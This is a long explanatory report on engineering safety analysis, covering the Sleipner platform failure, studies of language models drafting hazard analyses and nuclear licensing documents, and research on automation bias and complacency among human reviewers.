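The base was 110 metres high and consisted mainly of 24 large cells. The small triangular spaces between them were open to the sea. The builders were lowering the base into the water to fit the deck on top (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, 2000). When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, the wall of one of the triangular spaces gave way, and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank about 18 minutes later, after all 22 people on board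 had escaped (Industriminne Draugen, *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, 2018). The total loss was about $700 million.

Two mistakes had combined. One was in the computer analysis, which divided the structure into small blocks, called finite elements, and calculated the forces in each. At the ends of the wall, it underestimated the shear force, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) puts the shortfall at 43 per cent, *The Sleipner Incident* (NAFEMS, 2016) at about 45 per cent, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF at 47 per cent.

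The design rules also overestimated how much shear the wall could bear. According to the rules, it would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. It needed to withstand 70 metres safely, which meant holding until 105 with the usual safety margin.

The software examined several thousand locations on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Both mistakes made the ends of the wall look safe, so the software left them off the list. The engineers may have checked every listed location correctly and still missed the one that mattered. Collins and colleagues, two of whom the design firm had hired to study the failure, add that expensive and very formal quality assurance did not catch the mistakes either.

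A simple calculation would have caught the first error. Water presses evenly along the wall, so each end carries half the load, and an engineer can work out the shear exactly by hand. NAFEMS, an association for engineering analysis, writes that the designers apparently did not make this calculation.

Wackers disputes that there was an error, in the sense of a broken rule. The designers had filled in the corners of the triangular spaces to shorten the walls, which reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four. They considered this harmless. An outside verifier raised concerns about irregular elements, and two consultants then reviewed every one. The team corrected some but kept those in the triangular spaces, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, because its handbook allowed up to 45. The printed report showed only some of the results, and the rest went as data files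 to the firm that designed the steel reinforcement.

This account explains well how competent people accepted the figure, but the figure was still wrong by almost half. It also makes the case more worrying, because the reviewers asked about the right kind of problem but judged the answer by the same handbook and experience as the designers. Ivar Holand (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, recommended that commercial software automatically warn users when there is a risk of error. A warning about irregular elements might have helped, but the team already knew about them and had decided they did not matter.

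The same mistake was in the base of another platform, Draugen, which the same company was building for Shell. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered independent analyses, some in-house and some from outside. After about three months, their results agreed with the builder's own tests, and work resumed. Sigbjørn Egeland, who managed the construction of the base for Shell, recalled that from then on all important conclusions had to be checked with independent experts.

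The designers of Sleipner A's replacement used the hand methods of the first such platforms, from twenty years earlier, rather than wait for the flaws in the software to be found and corrected. By the time the new computer results were ready, the design was finished and most of the structure was built.

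## Hazard analyses written by language models

A language model may warn that the two pumps could lose power even if its input description never mentions an electrical supply, because its training data includes many accounts of pumps losing power. A tool that applies fixed rules to the same description cannot do this. But the language model may also overlook an electrical supply that the description does mention, which a correct rule-based tool would not do.

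### From a description to unsafe control actions

The simplest approach is to paste in a description and ask for a list of hazards. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, warns that the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Many newer tools therefore divide the work into steps. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool that does this for STPA:

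1. The model reads the system description and lists the losses to avoid.
2. It uses the description and the losses to list hazards.
3. It works out the control structure, meaning who or what controls the system and with which commands.
4. Ordinary software creates four slots for every command, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why that kind does not apply.
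5. The software creates another slot for each unsafe control action, and the model fills it with a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent the action.

An FMEA pipeline is similar, except that the model fills in the columns of the FMEA table.

Some tools give the model less to do. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) leave the losses, hazards and control structure to engineers and use the model for the later steps, where the number of entries grows fastest. By their count, a system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which describe how things could go wrong. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much of an automotive hazard analysis as they could, but still considered expert review crucial.

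If the model omits something in an early step, the analysis also lacks everything that would have followed from it. Suppose a controller can start and stop each of the two pumps, which makes four commands and 16 slots. An electrician can also open and close the breaker on the shared supply, which adds two commands and eight slots. If the model leaves the electrician out of the control structure, the software never creates those eight slots, and the finished report still shows that the model filled all 16 slots. The analysis then has no entry for opening the breaker while the plant needs cooling, and no constraint against it. At four loss scenarios per unsafe control action, up to 32 scenarios are missing as well.

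The effect of a missing hazard is harder to notice. If the list includes overheating but not overcooling, the model can mark "pumps run for too long" as not applicable without contradicting the list.

### Tests on older models

Engineers began using these models before there was much evidence of how well they worked. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) reports hearing of teams that used ChatGPT on safety-critical systems, but finding no careful studies of its strengths and limitations.

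In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) ran a small test of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, using three versions of a water heater, from a tank with one heating element to a system with valves and a heat exchanger. They asked it 78 questions about whether a particular command could make the water dangerously hot. Both researchers had experience with STPA, and they judged every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the answers and something incorrect in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 17 and then 36 per cent for the two more complex ones.

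One answer was correct that opening the inlet valve too early would not overheat the water. Its explanation, that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank, was wrong because incoming water can cool the tank. An engineer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the mistake. The test did not measure omissions because the researchers supplied every question.

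Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested GPT-4 on STPA in 2024. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it wrote, according to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026). In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but might outperform human experts with careful design.

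Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better scores with GPT-4o, which could also read a diagram of the control structure. It wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft brake in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

The second figure is too high. The researchers had also given the model hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend by arguing that a scenario may link to a hazard without going through a command. But a satellite scenario doesn't help someone analyse an aircraft brake. The researchers also acknowledge that the handbook is public, so its examples may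 have been in the model's training data.

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a process plant section by section and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, pressure and other quantities. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Similarity scores are a poor measure of safety work because a scenario can share most of its vocabulary with an expert's and still reverse cause and effect. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, and the other measures they proposed varied little.

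### Tests on models from 2026

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on automotive hazard analyses from industry. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level. The lowest, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and levels A to D require progressively stricter measures.

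The dataset contains 3,000 cases, and the researchers used 1,000 of them for testing. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. The models had to describe what could happen and then rate it. The researchers compared the ratings with those of certified safety engineers and wrote a few simple rules as a baseline. One rule gives the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

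| Rating | Simple rules | Best language model | Model set-ups the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| Safety level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 scored best on the safety level, but matched the engineers in only 41.5 per cent of cases. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated this easy to control and assigned level B, but a model rated it very hard to control, which raised the level to D.

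That error was on the side of caution, but many others were not. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly rated 41 per cent of level A to C cases as QM, up from 14.9 per cent. A hazard rated QM stays on the list, but the standard requires no special measures against it, so the rating has nearly the same practical effect as leaving the hazard out.

Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard descriptions as plausible, which is fair but incomplete. With worked examples in the prompt, the models nearly always identified the people at risk, but their best score for matching the engineers' account of how the event unfolds was only 0.2 out of 1. In one case the engineers described a collision on a downhill road with a car 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario as printed gives the distance but does not mention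 a slope, so the missing slope may not be the model's error.

The benchmark also supplies the malfunction, so it does not test whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has mentioned. Stronger models have come out since and may do better at the ratings.

Reviews of the wider literature report similar weaknesses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up drafting and offer new ideas about failures, but lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection scores as a limitation. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers and found recurring reports of missed rare hazards, duplicate or generic entries, and unstated assumptions.

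### A tool that analysed itself

Tetteh and colleagues point out that an analysis tool can itself affect safety, because it can invent a standard or fail to record which model wrote an entry. They therefore ran STPA on their own tool. They had used this kind of analysis to derive eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every request to the model. Another 21 principles cover the content of an analysis, such as considering all four kinds of unsafe control action.

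They then tested whether language models would arrive at the same principles when they analysed the tool. A program searched the resulting hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for phrases associated with each principle, and counted a principle if either of two models produced a match:

| Models | Content principles, out of 21 | Governance principles, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
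| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability, not the wording of the principles, was the limit. The difference between the pairs is large, but the claim that the stronger pair derived the principles from the tool's design is less well supported, because both pairs' instructions already contained all 29 principles. The weaker pair matched six governance principles in a run without instructions, so models can raise these issues unprompted, but there is no such run for the stronger pair.

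The researchers also argue that the governance phrases appear only when the analyzed system is an AI tool. Given the full instructions, the weaker pair matched none of the eight on three ordinary machines. But Claude Sonnet 4 matched an average of 3.7 in repeated runs on one of those machines, a medical infusion pump.

An early result also failed to replicate. In an exploratory run, the weaker pair had seemed to cover all the governance principles only when it received the fullest instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with settings meant to remove randomness, the pair matched six principles with no instructions and three with the full set. It averaged 4.7 and 3.0 over three such runs, and the researchers attributed most of the variation between sets of instructions to noise. An engineer who runs such a tool once cannot tell whether the result is typical.

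### Why a full table can still miss hazards

The tool creates a slot for every kind of unsafe control action, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed, as it could in a free-form list. But the model also writes the list of commands, and the tool cannot check that list against the real system.

Tetteh and colleagues used five models to analyze an emergency brake, the infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, although both received the same descriptions and had to fill every slot. At four slots per command, those averages correspond to about 11 and 46 commands, or more if the counts exclude slots marked as not applicable. Both models' analyses would look complete by the tool's own measure.

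The longer analysis may cover more of the system, or it may divide the same commands more finely, so it is not necessarily better. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison with experts' analyses, which the study does not include.

The wording of the description also affects the number of unsafe control actions produced. When the researchers described their own tool in 66, 227 and 490 words without changing its components, the weaker pair produced 60, 48 and 80 respectively.

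A filled slot may also contain very little. For eight slots, the software could not read DeepSeek-V3's answers and recorded them as "not applicable". The log records the fault, but a reader who sees only the table could mistake it for a judgement that the command is safe. In its analysis of the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots with unsafe control actions. This may be right, but a model that simply avoided answering "not applicable" would also fill every slot.

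### Compared with fixed rules

Unlike HiP-HOPS, a language model isn't guaranteed to find the failures that follow from the description it is given. It may miss the sentence about the supply, or mention the supply without identifying that both pumps depend on it.

A language model can also invent a plausible valve that is not in the system model, which a rule-based tool cannot do, or cite a standard that does not exist. Tetteh and colleagues' tool checks cited standards against a list of real ones, but a real standard may not contain the requirement attributed to it. On 20 requests that the researchers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations, instructing the model to follow the 21 content principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The researchers also wrote the scoring guide, and no outside safety engineers checked the results.

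Generic entries are harder to reject than false ones because they are usually true. "Pump fails due to inadequate maintenance" could apply to any pump, so the engineer learns nothing from it about the plant being analyzed.

Repeated runs can differ, and comparing them is difficult. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. The current version compares words but still misses many paraphrases.

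The main advantage of language models is that they can draw on broad knowledge that nobody put into the design model, so they can sometimes fill gaps in the source description. Diemert and Weber had to tell ChatGPT that their list of dangerous events was complete, because in earlier trials it had suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. GPT-4o likewise linked the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient, one of the handbook's radiation therapy hazards, to physical injury, a connection missing from the handbook's own list.

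Even wrong answers can be useful. Diemert and Weber found that reviewing ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led them to further insights of their own. They treated its answers as suggestions to examine rather than as a finished table to approve.

A study of usability inspection, in which people look for faults in a user interface, gives some idea of how much breadth might help. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors found 57 per cent of the defects and Gemini found 43 per cent. Together they found 84 per cent, more than the 75 per cent expected if their searches had been independent, so many of the defects Gemini found were ones the inspectors had missed. The gain may be smaller for hazard analysis, because an interface fault is visible on the screen, while a hazard may depend on something outside the design, like the ferry that set off the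 rental cars' anti-theft devices.

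## A test case in nuclear licensing

In most of the tests described so far, a language model received a short description of a small system. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear energy, gave a model the design records of a reactor project and had it write a chapter of the project's safety analysis. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors in the text and estimates that such drafts would roughly halve the work of writing.

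### The Idaho trial

The chapter was part of a preliminary documented safety analysis, which the US Department of Energy requires for its own nuclear facilities. It describes a planned facility, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and explains how the operators will manage safety. The facility, DOME, is a real test building for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, but the reactor inside it was a hypothetical gas-cooled design.

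The researchers generated only the first chapter, which describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case. The model therefore did not have to discover any hazards, and the project records already included a hazard evaluation and an FMEA.

The drafting tool was an unfinished Microsoft product running GPT-4o. It split the project's documents into passages, retrieved those that best matched each section of the chapter, and passed them to the model with instructions. This technique, *retrieval-augmented generation*, is meant to keep a model to the facts in the documents.

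The tool's performance depends partly on settings that readers of the finished chapter never see. When neighbouring passages did not overlap, the section on major structures did not reliably cover the cooling system. When the tool accepted loosely related passages, it added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres to the section with no clear basis in the project's documents. The researchers tried most settings only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

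### Errors that experts recognise and errors they have to look up

The containment building must hold in any radioactive material the reactor releases. To test it, engineers pump in air to 10 pounds per square inch above normal pressure and measure how much escapes. The design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool wrote 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the sources. Under the draft's limit, a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass when it should fail.

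Nuclear safety analysts who read the generated chapter found other mistakes. The chapter mentioned boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. It gave a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum that DOME can host. It also contained few numbers and included some of the tool's internal instructions and commentary.

The tool could not read tables or figures, so it missed parameters and system connections that appeared only there. Other numbers were missing because the hypothetical design did not yet specify them.

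A reactor specialist knows from memory that boric acid does not belong in this design, but the wrong leak limit looks plausible, and a reviewer has to check the design document to catch it. Sinha Roy and colleagues report the leak limit error from a separate comparison of models and do not say whether the analysts noticed it. The analysts' copy may not have contained the error, because the tool can write a different text on each run.

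For that comparison, the researchers generated the section on major structures with two newer models as well, and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| | GPT-4o in Microsoft's tool | GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

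Both newer models gave the correct leak limit. However, ChatGPT left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, and still scored 3 for both technical detail and completeness. The scoring guide defines a 3 as meeting minimum expectations.

Claude's perfect score does not rule out errors. Claude wrote that the protection system acts when two out of four channels signal a shutdown, but then described only three channels. The mismatch may come from the design records, or there may be a fourth channel elsewhere, but a reviewer should ask about it. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote the passage as an example of good technical detail and do not mention the mismatch.

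The comparison covers one section, and the chatbots also handled the source documents differently from Microsoft's tool, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the trial understates what newer models can do. The researchers used GPT-4o because the laboratory's secure government cloud did not yet allow anything more recent.

### Where the 50 per cent comes from

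After reading the chapter, the analysts estimated that starting from such a draft could save about half the time needed to write the safety analysis by hand. The estimate has some value because they had seen the boric acid and the stray commentary and still found the draft useful. But nobody wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison or timed the corrections. The estimate also extrapolates from one largely descriptive chapter to a document that includes accident analyses.

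Sinha Roy and colleagues become more confident later in the paper. They call the reduction "demonstrated" and expect any of the three models to save more than half the time.

The original plan was more rigorous. In an earlier report with the same title, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the generated document with DOME's approved safety analysis. Analysts who had not worked on the approved version would score the new one on a checklist that included time to completion, and Energy Department staff would then conduct a mock regulatory review. The team instead used a new document template with no published examples, so it could not compare the two documents section by section. It reports neither timings nor a mock review.

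The plan also suggested that the laboratory's digital approach might cut both writing time and regulatory review time by as much as 50 per cent, although the trial did not test review times. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated the suggestion in March, attributing it to "a recent study".

The study also did not measure how many errors the analysts missed. The researchers could have planted ten wrong values in the chapter and counted how many the analysts found. Without such a test, the analysts' comments show which errors they caught, but not what share of all the errors they caught.

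### 208 pages in a day

In March, the Department of Energy described another demonstration, which used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. The department authorises demonstration reactors under its own process, but commercial reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expects different documents. Gordian converted the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, and the department says a team would normally take four to six weeks.

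The day covers only generating the text. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts also wrote sets of instructions that told the tool what each section needed and required it to cite its sources and check its own work. The department has not published how long writing the instructions took, or how long a proper review of 208 pages would take.

One expert evaluated the result and, according to a department spokesperson, found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department was more enthusiastic in its own announcement, praising the document's rigour and depth and saying that the tool "comprehensively" identified missing information. Establishing that would require an independent list of the gaps, and the department does not mention one.

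Still, a tool that reports gaps in its sources is safer than one that fills them with plausible numbers. The spokesperson also said that the output was incomplete because the source documents were, which was "not a failure of the tool". That is a fair point, but whatever caused the gaps, they affect anyone who relies on the licensing application.

The tool also had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. An operating range covers the values at which a plant normally runs, while a safety limit is the value beyond which a barrier that holds in radioactive material may be damaged. Engineers set the automatic shutdown to trigger between the two, so that the reactor stops in time even if a sensor reads slightly low.

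Suppose gas normally leaves a reactor at 700 to 750 °C, the reactor shuts down automatically at 780 °C, and the safety limit is 850 °C. If a draft gives 850 °C as the top of the operating range, an engineer who relies on it may set the shutdown above that, and the reactor could pass its safety limit without shutting down. If the draft gives 750 °C as the safety limit, the error is on the cautious side, but an ordinary fluctuation would count as a violation.

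Citations offer little protection against this kind of mistake. A reviewer who looks up 850 °C will find it in the cited document with the right parameter and unit, and has to read the surrounding text to see that it is a limit. Looking up the leak limit of 10,500 would have exposed the error in it immediately.

### What the critics and the developers argue

In November 2025, before either project had published results, Guerra and Khlaaf criticised the use of generative AI in nuclear licensing in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. Their main objection is that licensing is meant to make sure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, rather than just to produce paperwork. The documents record that understanding. An engineer who has only corrected DOME's leak limit to 5,500 in a draft, without working out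 why it is 5,500, may not be able to judge whether a new reactor would require a lower one.

The Idaho trial gives this objection some support. None of the project team were nuclear safety specialists, and the specialists did not help write the prompts. Sinha Roy and colleagues count the first fact in the tool's favour, because non-specialists had produced a usable draft. The same fact is a reason for concern if Guerra and Khlaaf are right about licensing.

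Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that a model can write convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, and that reviewers tend to trust such text too much. Reviewing it carefully enough to avoid this would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. The experiment is weak evidence about nuclear engineers in late 2026, because it tested programming with tools from early 2025.

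Their prediction could still be right, depending on how thoroughly people check the draft. Suppose a chapter makes 400 factual statements and takes 100 hours to write by hand, and the analysts expect to need only 50 hours with a generated draft. If it takes ten minutes to trace each statement to its source, a full check takes about 67 hours. Unless the 50 hours already include that work, the total is 117 hours, which is longer than writing the chapter by hand. A chapter written by a person needs checking too, but its author has at least consulted the sources while writing it.

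Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that these tools need access to sensitive nuclear data, which could help someone build weapons. Developers can reduce the risk by running the tools on secure systems, but in Idaho this meant using an older model that made more mistakes. The Everstar demonstration avoided the problem by using public documents, but its next phase would need a secure system. The AI Now Institute's more recent *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further.

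Developers reply that engineers spend too much time compiling documents. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the seven years and $500 million that the reactor company NuScale spent on licensing with the 18 months that a presidential order now allows. The NRC's review of NuScale's application alone took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to the Idaho plan. If software writes the first draft, experts can spend their time refining and reviewing it. The Department of Energy's slogan is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

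When Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced its work with Microsoft, it stressed that the tool "does not perform analyses" and only assembles documents for people to verify. On this account, engineers have finished the analysis before the tool starts. This is a good answer to Guerra and Khlaaf when the task is to move finished analyses from one format to another, as in the Everstar demonstration. It is less convincing for an overview of the safety case, because deciding which systems keep the plant safe, and explaining why, is part of the analysis. The Idaho team also plans to go beyond assembly by using AI to draft safety documents for LOTUS, another test facility, and to bring together information on requirements, hazards and controls.

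Measured error rates would help to settle the disagreement. In a September 2025 presentation, *AI For Permitting*, Microsoft and Idaho staff told the NRC that they intended to quantify them. In the same presentation, Lacich estimated savings of 25 to 75 per cent on the cost of compiling documents. The report on the trial, five months later, contains scores and comments but no error rate.

### Regulators and applicants since summer 2026

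Plant operators have adopted AI quickly. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for the nuclear industry. By October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had had the chance to use AI in their operations, and most had done so, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). They do not necessarily use it to write safety analyses. In March, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found that language models still fell short of the performance it wanted on one common type of document, a request to amend an existing licence.

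The NRC uses AI too, and Graham (2026) reported in June, in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, that it was shortening the agency's reviews. The NRC's internal chatbot, SimplifAI, answers staff questions from agency documents. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) notes that SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model. The Idaho drafting tool also ran on one. If an applicant and a regulator use similar models, both might overlook the same mistake, just as a design and a fault tree can share an error when one model produces both.

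The NRC does not appear to have issued specific guidance for applicants who draft with AI. In February 2025 it was considering whether it needed a single guide to AI for its own staff and for applicants, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). In September 2026 it was still seeking feedback "to inform future regulatory approaches" at a public workshop, according to the NRC (2026) notice. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page that uses the US government's new term for AI, lists the workshop, a steering committee and a strategic plan among the agency's achievements, but as of early November it did not list any such guidance.

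The agency expects many more applications for advanced reactors. In September, GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a report by the US government's auditors, urged the agency to assess its staffing needs better. Faster drafting could add to its reviewers' workload.

The kind of conversion that Everstar had demonstrated became more useful in October 2026, when the NRC finalized a new licensing rule. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants for commercial licences may now draw on analyses and test data from the Energy Department's demonstration reactors. They remain responsible for meeting every requirement, and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A language model could help find these differences by comparing the documents for the two reactors. It could also hide a difference by copying a leak limit or a shutdown temperature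 from the demonstration reactor's documents into the application for a plant where that value does not apply.

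## Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Copying a shutdown temperature into the wrong plant's application does no harm if a reviewer notices in time. But reviews of generated work can fail in several ways, and these failures need different remedies. Take an engineer who regularly reviews generated FMEAs and now has to check the one for the two-pump system.

The engineer may defer to the draft. For example, the draft may contain a row in which a power cut stops only pump 1. The wiring diagram on the desk shows both pumps on the same supply, but the engineer assumes that the tool accounted for the wiring and approves the row. This is *automation bias*, in which the engineer relies on the tool's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence.

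Or the engineer may have stopped checking samples of the output against the evidence. When the tool was new, the engineer traced every tenth row back to the design documents. Because the first forty tables contained hardly any mistakes, the engineer now just reads the rows and signs. This is *complacency*, which means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants.

The engineer may also have lost the ability to do the analysis unaided. This is *loss of skill*, and more effort will not fix it. For example, if the tool goes offline and someone has to write the table from the wiring diagrams, an engineer who last did this five years ago may not know where to begin.

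A reminder to check may help a complacent engineer, but it will not help one who would not recognise the mistake. The problems can also reinforce each other, because an engineer who stops tracing rows gets less practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) likewise distinguishes a reviewer who defers to an aid from one whose competence has deteriorated.

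A busy engineer can over-rely on a tool without trusting it much, for example by signing a table while doubting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling. Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of the behaviour, so they respond with training or new procedures that address only some of those causes.

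### A wrong row and a missing row

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A *commission error* is following the aid's wrong output although contrary evidence was available. A single row of the two-pump FMEA can lead to either:

| | Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct row | Electrical supply | No power | Both pumps stop and cooling flow is lost |
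| Draft that invites a commission error | Electrical supply | No power | Pump 1 stops and pump 2 keeps the flow going |
| Draft that invites an omission error | (no row) | | |

An engineer reading a generated safety analysis table can catch a wrong row by looking up what it says. To find a missing row, the engineer has to start from the wiring diagram instead and check where each part appears in the table.

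### Students with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an early experiment on both errors. The experiment matches one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone.

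Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
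| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all of them. Yet the students underrated the aid. They put its reliability at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

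The aid still improved the overall score, possibly by more than the table shows. The totals add up only if the students without the aid got all six wrong-instruction events right, although they got 18 per cent of the ordinary events wrong. Skitka may have given them full marks on those six by default, because they had no instruction to follow.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs did no better than individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events.

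The failure of the pairs is limited evidence against using a second reviewer for an FMEA, because the second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A second FMEA reviewer would not normally have another task to do at the same time.

Professionals make these errors too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not do so. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. According to Gan and Gan, the review found that experts are also susceptible and that training and instructions had not prevented the problem.

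### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medicine has produced the most controlled experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions.

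Stein reports that advice from an accurate model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's advice came with explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The explanations therefore did little to help people reject wrong answers.

Stein describes the loss as more than three times the gain, although the ratio ranges from 2.6 to 3.9 depending on which gain is used. At these ratios, AI advice would still raise average accuracy if less than about 20 to 28 per cent of it were biased. This assumes that clinicians who met both kinds of advice in the same week would react to each as they did in the trial, which the trial does not establish.

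Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent and the most experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. A real product that was wrong on 30 per cent of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they would receive it.

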